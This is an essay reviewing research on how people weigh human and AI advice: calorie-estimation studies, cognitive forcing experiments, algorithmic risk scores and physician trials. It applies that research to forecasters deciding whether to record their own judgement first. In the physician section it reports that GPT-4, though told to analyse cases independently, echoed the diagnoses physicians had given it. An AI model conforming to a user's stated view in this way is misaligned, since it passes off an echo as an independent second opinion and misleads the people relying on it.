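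The other reason is that people who recorded first tended to follow advice when it was close to their own guess and ignore it when it was far away. This works well for guessing ages, since anyone can see that 20 is wrong for a man of 40, but less well for forecasting a central bank's next decision. Suppose the analyst stays at 40% and the AI's probability is correct. Staying put adds only 0.0025 to her expected one-sided Brier score if the AI's estimate was 45%, but 0.09, or 36 times as much, if it was 70%. Ignoring distant advice protects her from the AI's worst mistakes, but it also makes her miss its most valuable corrections. Whether the habit helps overall depends on how often she is the one who is wrong when they strongly disagree.

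### Estimating calories without knowing the food

In their first study, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked 67 undergraduates 20 questions about the calories in foods such as a bowl of cooked rice. Each student received a flat fee plus one Israeli shekel, about $0.25, for every estimate within 15% of the correct answer. For each question, 34 students saw the name of the food, entered an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The other 33 saw only a letter, as in "one serving of K", and six estimates from people who had known what the food was. A computer drew the advice at random from pools of 100 earlier estimates, and the students knew this.

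In the paper's example, a student who thinks an orange has 100 calories sees estimates of 90, 84, 320, 140 and 50. Another student, who has to estimate the calories in "D", sees the same five numbers plus 120.

The students who knew the food did worse than those who didn't in all three studies. The errors below are in calories, and the last column gives the error students would have made by averaging all the estimates they had, including their own if they had entered one.

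| Group | Recorded own estimate first | Other people's estimates | Mean error | Error of plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1, food named | Yes | 5 | 76.2 | 55.2 |
| Study 1, food hidden | No | 6 | 66.0 | 54.9 |
| Study 2, food named | No | 6 | 76.0 | 53.6 |
| Study 2, food hidden | No | 6 | 66.1 | 54.8 |
| Study 3, food named | No | 5 | 78.2 | 58.3 |
| Study 3, food hidden | No | 5 | 63.9 | 56.6 |
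| Study 3, same people once they learned the food | No | 5 | 66.2 | 56.6 |

Advice helped the students in Study 1 who knew the food. Their error fell from 91.2 calories to 76.2, but a plain average would have reduced it to 55.2, so they got only about 40% of the available improvement. They kept their first estimate exactly in 52.5% of cases. Averaging two estimates drawn at random from the pools gave an error of 74.1, and averaging three gave 66.8. These students had six estimates, counting their own, but did only about as well as someone averaging two.

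The students who did not know the food had no reason to favour any one number. They gave the first estimate in their list as their final answer only 12.3% of the time, and their answers were closer to the average of the six estimates. They were still about 11 calories less accurate than if they had simply used that average.

They also did not realise they were doing better. On average, they put the chance that an answer was within 15% of the truth at 47%, compared with 56% for the students who knew the food. If an organisation asks its forecasters which way of working they prefer, they may choose the one that makes them feel surer, even if it is less accurate.

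The students in Study 1 who knew the food also wrote down an estimate, so either the knowledge or the writing could have caused the discounting. Study 2 separated the two by not requiring any of its 89 participants to enter a first estimate. All of them saw six estimates, but half also saw the food's name and the other half saw only a letter. The gap between the groups was almost exactly the same size as in Study 1, with errors of 76.0 and 66.1. It should have disappeared if writing a number down had caused the problem.

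Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people who know the food form an estimate in their heads and favour advice close to it. They can't observe this directly, but it would explain why the answers of people who knew the food were on average 69.4 calories from the average of the advice, compared with 43.4 for those who didn't.

In Study 3, which had 92 participants, one group estimated a food's calories from five other people's estimates without knowing what the food was. They then learned its name and could revise their answer. They did so about 80% of the time, and the two answers were on average 55.8 calories apart. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44% to 60%, but their error barely changed, from 63.9 to 66.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their revised error was still well below the 78.2 of people who saw the name and the advice together.

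### Why the results are compatible

In the experiments on ages, everyone could judge the photograph, and Rader and colleagues varied whether they did so before or after seeing the advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel varied whether people could judge the food at all. So the two findings can both be true: people with an opinion use advice better if they form the opinion first, and people with no opinion would use it better still.

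The calorie studies also allow a rough comparison between recording an estimate first and seeing the advice first. In Study 1, the people who knew the food recorded an estimate before seeing the advice and had an error of 76.2. Their counterparts in Study 2 saw the advice straight away and had an error of 76.0. The two studies used different students and slightly different numbers of advisers, so this is not a proper experiment on order. But I see no sign that recording an estimate first made people waste more of the advice.

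Forecasters may discount an AI's estimate whether or not they record their own judgement first, which bears on the common worry that recording a judgement makes people stubborn. An analyst who follows central banks will have some idea of the chance of a rate cut as soon as she reads the question, and showing her the AI's estimate at the same moment does not remove that idea.

A class exercise with film forecasts gives some reason to worry that writing down a judgement makes people cling to it. In the exercise, described in the University of Iowa's *Study suggests investors could be hurt by relying on their own research* (2016), each student researched a film, wrote a report forecasting its takings over four weeks, and then traded contracts on the result in a prediction market. In three of the four markets, more than half of the trades took place before the film opened. Trading slowed once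 reviews and early takings were available, even when these suggested that the students' forecasts were wrong. Tom Gruca, one of the researchers, thinks that writing the analysis deepened the students' overconfidence. But every student wrote a report, so their attachment to their forecasts could have come from doing the research rather than from writing it up.

The number of advisers also differed. In the survey on ages, people saw one suggestion, which they believed was one person's answer. In the calorie studies they saw five or six. Earlier work by Yaniv and a colleague found that people give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them, so the cost of favouring one's own opinion grows with the number of advisers. Suppose everyone's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a forecaster always puts 70% of the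 weight on her own estimate:

| Equally good advisers | Ideal weight on own estimate | Error at ideal weight | Error with 70% on own estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 8.2 | 14.3 |

She loses about a point by favouring her own opinion when she has one adviser, but with five, her error is about 75% larger than it needs to be. People in the calorie studies therefore had much more to gain from putting their own opinions aside.

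The ideal weight for advice depends on its accuracy, not on how many estimates it includes. An AI system usually gives one estimate, like the single suggestion in the survey on ages. But if its errors were as small as those of the average of five such forecasters, about 9 points, and independent of the analyst's, it should also get five-sixths of the weight. An analyst who treated it as one more colleague would lose as much accuracy as someone who ignored most of a panel.

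In the survey on ages, people who saw the suggestion before the photograph did not use it well, but in Study 3 on calories, people who saw the advice before the food's name did much better than those who saw both together. The calorie group had five numbers, which showed them a typical answer and how much people disagreed, and they had to turn these into an estimate before learning the food. When they learned what the food was, that estimate may already have felt like their own. The people guessing ages had only one number, from a stranger. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, but it suggests an order that neither paper tested with AI, in which the forecaster works out a number from several models' estimates before reading the question. That would be hard to arrange outside a laboratory, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel say that hiding the subject may not be practical in real settings.

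### Why people favour their own opinions

Why people discount advice affects whether changing the order of advice could reduce the discounting. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons for them but can't see the reasons behind anyone else's. A student might base her estimate on a label she remembers reading on a bag of rice, but she sees only a figure from "advisor #26".

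They consider two other explanations that would give recording a bigger role. People might anchor on their own first number, or feel committed to it once they have stated it. The researchers doubt both, because people discounted the advice in Studies 2 and 3 without having stated a number, and because the students worked alone at a computer on neutral questions with money at stake for accuracy. The argument against commitment is fairly strong for that setting, but it does not cover a forecaster whose name appears beside her estimate in a report to her manager. The argument against anchoring is weaker, because people could also anchor on a number they have only thought of.

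If people discount advice mainly because they can't see the reasons behind it, they should discount an AI's estimate less when it comes with an explanation than when it is only a figure of 70%. The analyst could then see, for example, that the AI had taken an emergency meeting into account. But an explanation could also make a bad estimate more persuasive, so her forecasts would not necessarily improve.

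Discounting advice may also be correct. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that suspending judgement matters less when the person deciding knows more than her advisers. Their participants were about as well informed as their advisers. In the calorie studies, the students' first estimates had the same average error as a single piece of advice, 91.2 calories. A superforecaster, by contrast, may be right to give a weak model's forecast little weight.

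### Agreement and overconfidence

In several experiments, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022, *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*) varied the quality of the adviser and measured how closely the advice matched the person's first opinion. When a good adviser largely agreed, people barely changed their estimates but became significantly more confident. Since most people are too confident to begin with, this can make their overconfidence worse.

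The weight of advice can't detect this, because it measures only how far the estimate moves. Soll and colleagues therefore looked at the range of answers a person considers possible and how likely she thinks each one is. A person who first thought that a food probably had between 60 and 140 calories might, after getting advice, think it probably had between 85 and 115, with the same best guess of 100.

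When people estimate calories, this extra confidence doesn't change the estimate. But a probability forecast expresses how sure the forecaster is, so extra confidence can change it directly. Suppose the analyst thinks a rate cut is 80% likely, sees that the AI's forecast is also 80%, and raises hers to 94%.

That may be right or a serious mistake, depending on where the two estimates came from. Suppose a cut would have seemed 50% likely without any evidence. An estimate of 80% then means the analyst's evidence favours a cut by 4 to 1. If the AI reached 80% from separate evidence that is just as strong, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if both relied on the same speech by the bank's governor, the AI's estimate adds no information and the forecast should stay at 80%. Raising it to 94% would worsen her expected one-sided Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18.

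Forecasters and AI systems often draw on the same news, so agreement between them is usually weaker evidence than it seems. Recording a forecast first helps a little. If the analyst sees the AI's 80% and then arrives at 78%, she may take the match as confirmation even though the AI's number influenced her forecast. If she wrote down 78% beforehand, the AI's number did not cause the match. Rader and colleagues' results suggest that she might still make too much of it, since people who had guessed first felt confident when the advice was close to their guess. She should ask whether the AI knew anything she did not, and leave her forecast alone if it didn't.

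### What to expect with AI advice

The two papers lead to two predictions about recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. It should protect forecasters when the AI is wrong, because they don't start from the AI's number and can compare it with their own estimate. They should also benefit less from the AI when it is right, because people favour their own estimates over better ones.

Here is how the two could trade off for an analyst whose own estimate is 40%. On some questions the AI gives 70% and is right. She finishes at 67% if she sees its estimate first and at 50% if she records hers first. On others the AI has misread a press release and gives 95%, while the true chance is 40%. She then finishes at 80% with advice first and 45% with recording first. The figures, which are invented, show how much each choice adds to her expected one-sided score:

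| | Advice first | Recording first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| AI wrong | 0.160 | 0.003 |

Recording her judgement first prevents much larger mistakes than it causes, so it would be worthwhile if the AI made this sort of error on more than about one question in five. With a very reliable AI, it would make her forecasts worse. If she would have discounted the AI just as much without recording her judgement, as Study 2 on calories suggests, then recording does less harm than this table implies and would be worthwhile even if the AI made this error less often.

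The protection also depends on the analyst keeping her estimate to herself. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) argues that people who think a decision through before asking for advice are more likely to reveal their view when they ask, which can sway the adviser. The paper is about human advisers, but an analyst who types "I think it's about 40%, do you agree?" into a chatbot could create the same problem. She should record her estimate somewhere the AI can't read it.

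It is uncertain how far either prediction applies to skilled forecasters. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles, 82% of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, students or other lay people receive an anonymous person's estimate and decide within minutes. A professional forecaster may spend hours on a question, knows something of the AI's record and can go back to the evidence when she and the AI disagree. Her first estimate should be better than a student's guess about calories, so keeping it should gain her more accuracy when the AI is wrong and lose her less when the AI is right. But she also has more reasons for her own estimate, which on Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's account would make her discount the AI's more.

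*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on AI advice with 240 trainee teachers. The results support the prediction that judging first makes people less susceptible to bad advice. When the advice was good, the group that judged first did slightly worse, but the difference could be chance, so it remains unsettled whether judging first makes good advice less useful.

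## Lay people made to decide before the AI answers

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by making them decide before they see it. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are meant to stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that occurs to them. The best-known experiments with AI date from 2019 to 2024 and used either a simple statistical model or a simulated AI with deliberate errors. The advice was much weaker than today's, so these experiments are now mostly useful as evidence of how people treat a machine's advice.

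### Choosing what to take off the plate

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten. They then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Random guessing would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both right 1%.

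A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrates, which was always low in them. For example, given a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation that listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared the four best replacements. The three forcing designs offered the same suggestion and explanation in different ways:

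- *Update:* participants made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. This is recording first.
- *On demand:* participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- *Wait:* participants saw the suggestion after 30 seconds, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
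| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of people who removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. People in the forcing groups still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would raise accuracy over all the questions, but it did not.

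These figures imply that when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once removed the right ingredient on about 72% of questions, compared with about 67% for people in the forcing designs. The forcing groups' 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and their 5-point loss on the rest almost cancel out. At these rates, forcing would break even with an AI that was wrong on about one question in five, and would lower accuracy with a more accurate AI. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

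Buçinca and colleagues pool all three forcing designs in their figures and give no separate numbers for the people who decided first. They report only that the designs did not differ significantly. Only about 44 people used each design, and each saw three wrong suggestions, so the study could have missed even a fairly large difference. If the people who decided first were typical of the pooled group, about half of them had the right ingredient before they saw a wrong suggestion, and nearly half of those then gave it up.

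Buçinca and colleagues say that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings differed little. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but that difference could be due to chance. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less, perhaps simply because they had caught its mistakes.

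The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thinking, and split participants into a higher and a lower half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, though the smaller rise could be chance. The two halves gained about equally in choosing which ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence that people who enjoy thinking benefit more comes from the harder task of getting both choices right. Skilled forecasters probably resemble the higher half, which also liked forcing less.

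### Predicting defendants' and borrowers' behaviour

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, gave lay people two real forecasting tasks. In one, 1,156 people from Mechanical Turk each read short profiles of 40 criminal defendants whom US courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each defendant would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that each of 40 borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers knew all the outcomes and paid bonuses based on the Brier score. They also trained a statistical model for each task to produce a risk score. The model for defendants was about as accurate as those US courts use.

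They randomly assigned participants to six groups. One saw no risk score, and another saw it beside the profile. A third made a prediction from the profile alone, then saw the score and predicted again. The other three saw the score beside the profile with an addition: an explanation of the score, an answer box already filled in with it, or the true outcome after each prediction. The table converts Green and Chen's results to one-sided Brier scores, where lower is better:

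| | Defendants | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No risk score | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| Risk score beside the profile | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| Recording first: first prediction | 0.228 | 0.201 |
| Recording first: final prediction | 0.218 | 0.187 |
| Risk score, then true outcome after each prediction | 0.249 | 0.221 |
| Risk score alone | 0.197 | 0.177 |

The groups given an explanation or a filled-in answer did not differ significantly from the group that saw only the score. People who recorded a judgement first were the most accurate in both tasks, but only slightly more accurate than people who saw the score beside the profile. Everyone would have done better by copying the model.

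People who recorded a prediction first got most of the benefit before they saw the score for that case. Their first predictions were much better than those of people who never saw a score, and almost as good as those of people looking at one. These first predictions accounted for about 70% of their total improvement on defendants and 75% on loans. Green and Chen's explanation is that seeing the score after each prediction taught people to make better predictions on later cases.

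People may simply have learned roughly how common these outcomes were. About 32% of the defendants broke the terms of their release and 26% of the borrowers defaulted. Someone who answered 30% every time could expect to score 0.219 on defendants and 0.194 on loans, which is about as good as the best human group on the first task and not much worse on the second. People without a score did no better on defendants than if they had answered 50% every time, so they had a lot to gain from learning these rates. A trained forecaster starts from a comparison class, so she already has that information. She would gain less from this kind of practice, unless she answered many similar questions and the AI's advice drew on information she did not have.

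Revealing the true outcome after each prediction removed most or all of the benefit of the risk score. Participants began to treat the task as a series of yes/no guesses. On loans, they answered 0% nearly three times as often after seeing one outcome. It may therefore be better to give forecasters feedback as an average score over many questions.

### Reliance and fairness

Green and Chen's results give little sign that recording a judgement first makes people underuse good advice, although the experiments on human advice suggested it might. Across the groups who saw a risk score, those that matched it more often were more accurate, and the group that recorded first was the most accurate. Recording first apparently helped by bringing people's judgements closer to those of a good model.

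Recording a judgement first did not help participants tell when the model was wrong. Those who did so did not give the risk score significantly more weight on cases where it turned out to be accurate, in either task. They also judged the model's overall accuracy poorly, as people whose 40 cases happened to be ones the model predicted well rated it as less accurate. The case-by-case test is harsh, because chance makes even good forecasts look wrong on some cases, but these participants showed no sign of recognising which of two estimates was worse.

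Green and Chen also checked whether people used the model differently for Black and white defendants. They looked at cases where the score was higher than people's unaided estimate and so likely to push predictions up. When the score appeared beside the profile, people gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38. Among people who recorded their own estimate first, the gap was 0.07. Part of the drop may come from how the weights were measured. For people who recorded first, the researchers calculated the weight from each person's own first estimate, but for the others they used the average estimate of the group that saw no score.

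Another measure avoids this problem by comparing final predictions with the risk score. Relative to the score, people who saw it beside the profile rated Black defendants 2.3 percentage points riskier than white defendants. Among people who recorded a prediction first, the gap was 0.6 points, the smallest of any group and not quite statistically significant. This is a separate argument for recording first in tasks where prejudice is a danger, though the evidence comes from lay people, not judges.

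### Good first judgements that people then abandon

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, measured people's accuracy before and after they saw bad advice. In their first experiment, 150 lay people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

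Half the participants judged each case first, choosing a high, medium or low probability of guilt. They then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or modify it. The other half confirmed or modified the AI's rating first, then gave a judgement of their own.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first were right before they saw its rating, but only 43% afterwards. In the other group, 34% were right when they confirmed or modified the AI's rating, and 37% were right in their final judgement. The difference between 43% and 37% could be due to chance.

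Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong rating, 32 kept or reached the right answer, and the other 32 settled on "medium". Most of the wrong answers were therefore compromises. A forecaster could make the same mistake by moving from a sound 40% to 65% after seeing the AI's badly mistaken 95%, even though she never believed the AI's number.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine cases with clearer statements, and the AI was wrong in three of them. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had. The difference disappeared once everyone had seen the ratings. When they confirmed or modified the AI's rating, 31% of the group that judged first were right on all three of these cases, compared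 with 30% of the other group.

The results for correct advice are less informative. In the first experiment, 63% of people who had seen correct ratings judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen them. The larger experiment found no significant difference. Neither comparison shows whether judging first led to worse final answers, because the people who judged first had not yet received the advice.

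The design may have made it easier for people to abandon their first judgements. After judging a case, they had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so the default final answer was the AI's rating and not their own. A forecasting tool could make the person's own judgement the default. Green and Chen found that filling in the answer box with the model's number made no significant difference, which suggests that the default has little effect, but everyone in that comparison saw the number before answering.

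Agudo and colleagues recommend that a person judge first, the AI then give a second opinion, and a third person or a committee settle any disagreement. This would keep good first judgements from being lost, since the people who made them would not revise them.

### Recording, delay or extra effort

People who record a judgement first also spend longer on the question and study the evidence without distraction. Any of the three could explain a gain. Buçinca and colleagues came closest to separating them, with a design that made people wait but didn't require them to write anything down. The researchers expected people to form an answer in their heads during the wait. Those who waited did not do significantly worse than those who recorded an answer first, so there is no evidence that writing it down helped, but the groups were too small to rule that out.

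The on-demand design is harder to interpret. Participants who didn't click the button never saw the wrong suggestion, so they could avoid following it without thinking more carefully.

In a 2022 post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, Jessica argues that the effect of a forcing design mainly measures how much people gain just by concentrating. On this view, people who record a judgement first should be compared with a group that sees the advice at once but has a good reason to concentrate. People doing small online tasks for a few dollars often have little reason to. Professional forecasters who expect a score on every question may already concentrate as hard as recording first would make them, in which case they would gain less from it.

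Making people think about an AI's answer also works only if thinking can reveal the mistake. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, meant to make people work out the rest, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, people can check an answer quite easily once they see the reasons for it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five other studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

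An analyst can't check a 70% chance of a rate cut in this way. She can look for errors in the reasoning, such as a misread press release, but that may take as long as making her own forecast. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Predicting violence is closer to forecasting than swapping ingredients is, so this result is a reason not to expect too much from forcing in general.

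### Newer experiments with language models

Yan's 2026 experiment with trainee teachers is the most direct recent test, and it found that judging first protected people from misleading advice. Other researchers have varied when people can use a language model or when they see its output, but have not asked only one group to record an answer.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people in the US to imagine they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the water supply and was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all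 of it or none of it.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those who had it only for the first third scored 3.80 on average, compared with 2.75 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to do better. Late access also seems to have been better than no access in the 30-minute condition, because those essays covered the two sides more evenly with a similar number of arguments. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly varied between groups, so they could not have learned from experience which order suited them.

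The markers counted sound arguments, references and assessments of sources, so a high score does not mean that the decision was right. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, and a stronger one might have helped people more even when they had 30 minutes. Still, the result suggests that a first judgement is useful only if people have enough time to form it. An analyst with an afternoon for one question may benefit from working alone first, but one who has to answer thirty in a morning may only be recording hunches.

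*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) tested the effect of showing people an AI summary before or after the evidence it summarises. The researchers showed 278 people in the US four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description, then rated it again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and again after reading four of the reviews. Half read the summary before the reviews, and the rest read it after them. The researchers edited the summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative, so the summaries sometimes contradicted the reviews.

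The summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People also underestimated the summary's effect. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%.

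Everyone in this study recorded a rating before seeing either source, and the summary still had a strong effect when it came first. They based that rating on little more than a seller's description, so they had few reasons to defend it. There was also no correct answer, so the study can't show whether people followed the summary too much. Still, the result suggests a way that recording first could fail for a forecaster. An analyst might ask a language model to summarise the week's news on the central bank, write down 40%, and then look at the model's forecast of 70%. If the summary left out the governor's speech, her 40% already reflects the model's mistake, even though she recorded it before seeing the forecast.

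## Physicians randomised to go before or after the AI

Physicians resemble professional forecasters more closely than people doing small online tasks do, because they are trained experts working on problems from their own field. Several research teams have compared physicians who see an AI's answer before giving their own with physicians who see it afterwards, and neither order has been consistently better. One trial also showed that a language model given a physician's answer may change its own advice to match. This problem could not arise in the experiments with lay people, where the advice was fixed in advance.

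*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, in which 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. The researchers gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, long instructions for working with a physician. They enrolled physicians in December 2024 and January 2025, so the model was much weaker than today's.

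### Two orders and a written comparison

Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as a further test. Two other physicians graded the answers out of 19 points without knowing who or what had produced them.

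The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and could read its analysis before writing anything. The 43 in the AI-second group answered alone, using ordinary sources such as Google and PubMed, and then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI gave its own analysis, then synthesised the two opinions in a table showing whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique. Physicians could question the AI about any of it before keeping or revising their answers. The AI-first group could also get a synthesis but did not have to look at it.

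Physicians scored 75% on average with ordinary sources, 82% when the AI went second and 85% when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87%. (The 90% in the paper's summary is close to the median, which was 89.5%.)

The 75% is the average score of the answers that the AI-second group wrote before seeing the AI, not the score of a separate control group, so part of their rise to 82% could come from taking a second look at the case. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the AI going second to 7.6 points in favour of it going first, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

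The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient but carry only 4 of the 19 points. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points, but it is probably too narrow because the test treated every case as independent even though most physicians answered several.

In the AI-second group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's advice, fell in 12 (8%) and otherwise stayed the same. The rises total 102 points and the falls 13, so consulting the AI helped far more than it hurt. Everett and colleagues do not report whether the AI's advice was wrong in the 12 cases that got worse. It is also impossible to count how often the AI made the other group's answers worse, because those physicians did not answer before seeing its advice.

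Answering before the AI added little time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physician went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference grew to about a minute and a half when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

### When the AI reads the physician's answer

The model had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering what the physician had written. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the model was not doing this. The team then picked 29 cases from each group, all from two of the six case descriptions, and compared the AI's diagnoses with those physicians in the AI-second group had written on their own.

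When the AI had seen the physician's answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 cases (48%). When it had gone first, its list included all three in only one case (3%). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they used another language model to judge which diagnoses matched. Still, the difference for diagnoses is too large to be explained by chance.

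The system was supposed to suggest five diagnoses. If three repeat the physician's own, at most two can be ones she missed. She may also take the overlap as independent support for her view and become more confident in it.

The trial does not isolate the effect of physicians thinking first, because it varied both when they read the AI's advice and whether the AI had been given their answers. Everett and colleagues did not test whether the AI's lists were less accurate when it had those answers. The 87% for the AI alone comes from the AI-first group, where it did not have them. The two groups may therefore have received advice of different quality, which could account for some of the 8.9-point gap.

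A forecaster could lose some of the AI's help in the same way without noticing. Suppose the AI would put the chance of a rate cut at 70% by itself, but lowers this to 60% after reading the forecaster's estimate of 40%. She then moves halfway to the AI's number and finishes at 50%. Her weight of advice is 0.5, but she has moved only a third of the way to the AI's independent estimate of 70%.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people also do this with human advisers, including their own estimate between 20% and 50% of the time when asking for a number. The journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (December 18th, 2024)* (OBHDP, 2024), gives the example of asking how long a project will take and adding, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" People were more likely to include an estimate when they wanted to seem capable, and doing so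 did make a better impression. But they gained less from averaging the two opinions, because the adviser's errors had become more like their own.

Reif and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments with 2,109 people that thinking first makes people more likely to include their own answer when they ask for advice. An organisation that tells its forecasters to think before consulting the AI may therefore get more questions that contain the forecaster's answer. That would be a serious mistake, because the second opinion adds more accuracy than any later one, provided it is independent, as Larrick (2026) points out in *Including anchors when seeking advice*.

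The analyst should therefore keep her 40% from the AI while it makes its own estimate. Telling the AI to ignore her estimate is not enough, since GPT-4 was given such an instruction and was still influenced. A prompt reproduced in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) partly does this. It requires the model to ask whether the physician wants to share her assessment before it starts. If she declines, the model analyses the case alone and invites her to add her reasoning afterwards. As that paper's title indicates, a physician's input can also steer a model towards better recommendations, and withholding it loses that benefit. The analyst can keep most of the benefit by showing the AI her estimate after its first answer is saved.

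### Physicians and wrong advice

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their trial did not measure overreliance directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did. Its participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations on six cases, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors on three of the six.

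Physicians offered the error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. Consulting the AI was optional, and the physicians had been warned about its mistakes during the course. The trial did not test whether recording a diagnosis first would have helped.

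*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives some idea of how much a first answer protects against overreliance. The accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model's help. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time.

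Citations made physicians much more likely to follow advice, whether it was correct or not. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% when it did not. They resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time when it had a citation and 92% when it had none. Similarly, a forecaster who has written down a probability of 40% might keep to it when the AI gives 95% without explanation, but give way once the AI cites a news report, even if it has misread the report.

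Two experiments with physicians compared the two orders more directly. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis, saw it together with the patient's information, or never saw it. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate and best calibrated, and those without advice did worst. Those who diagnosed first were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect and benefited more from good advice that contradicted them.

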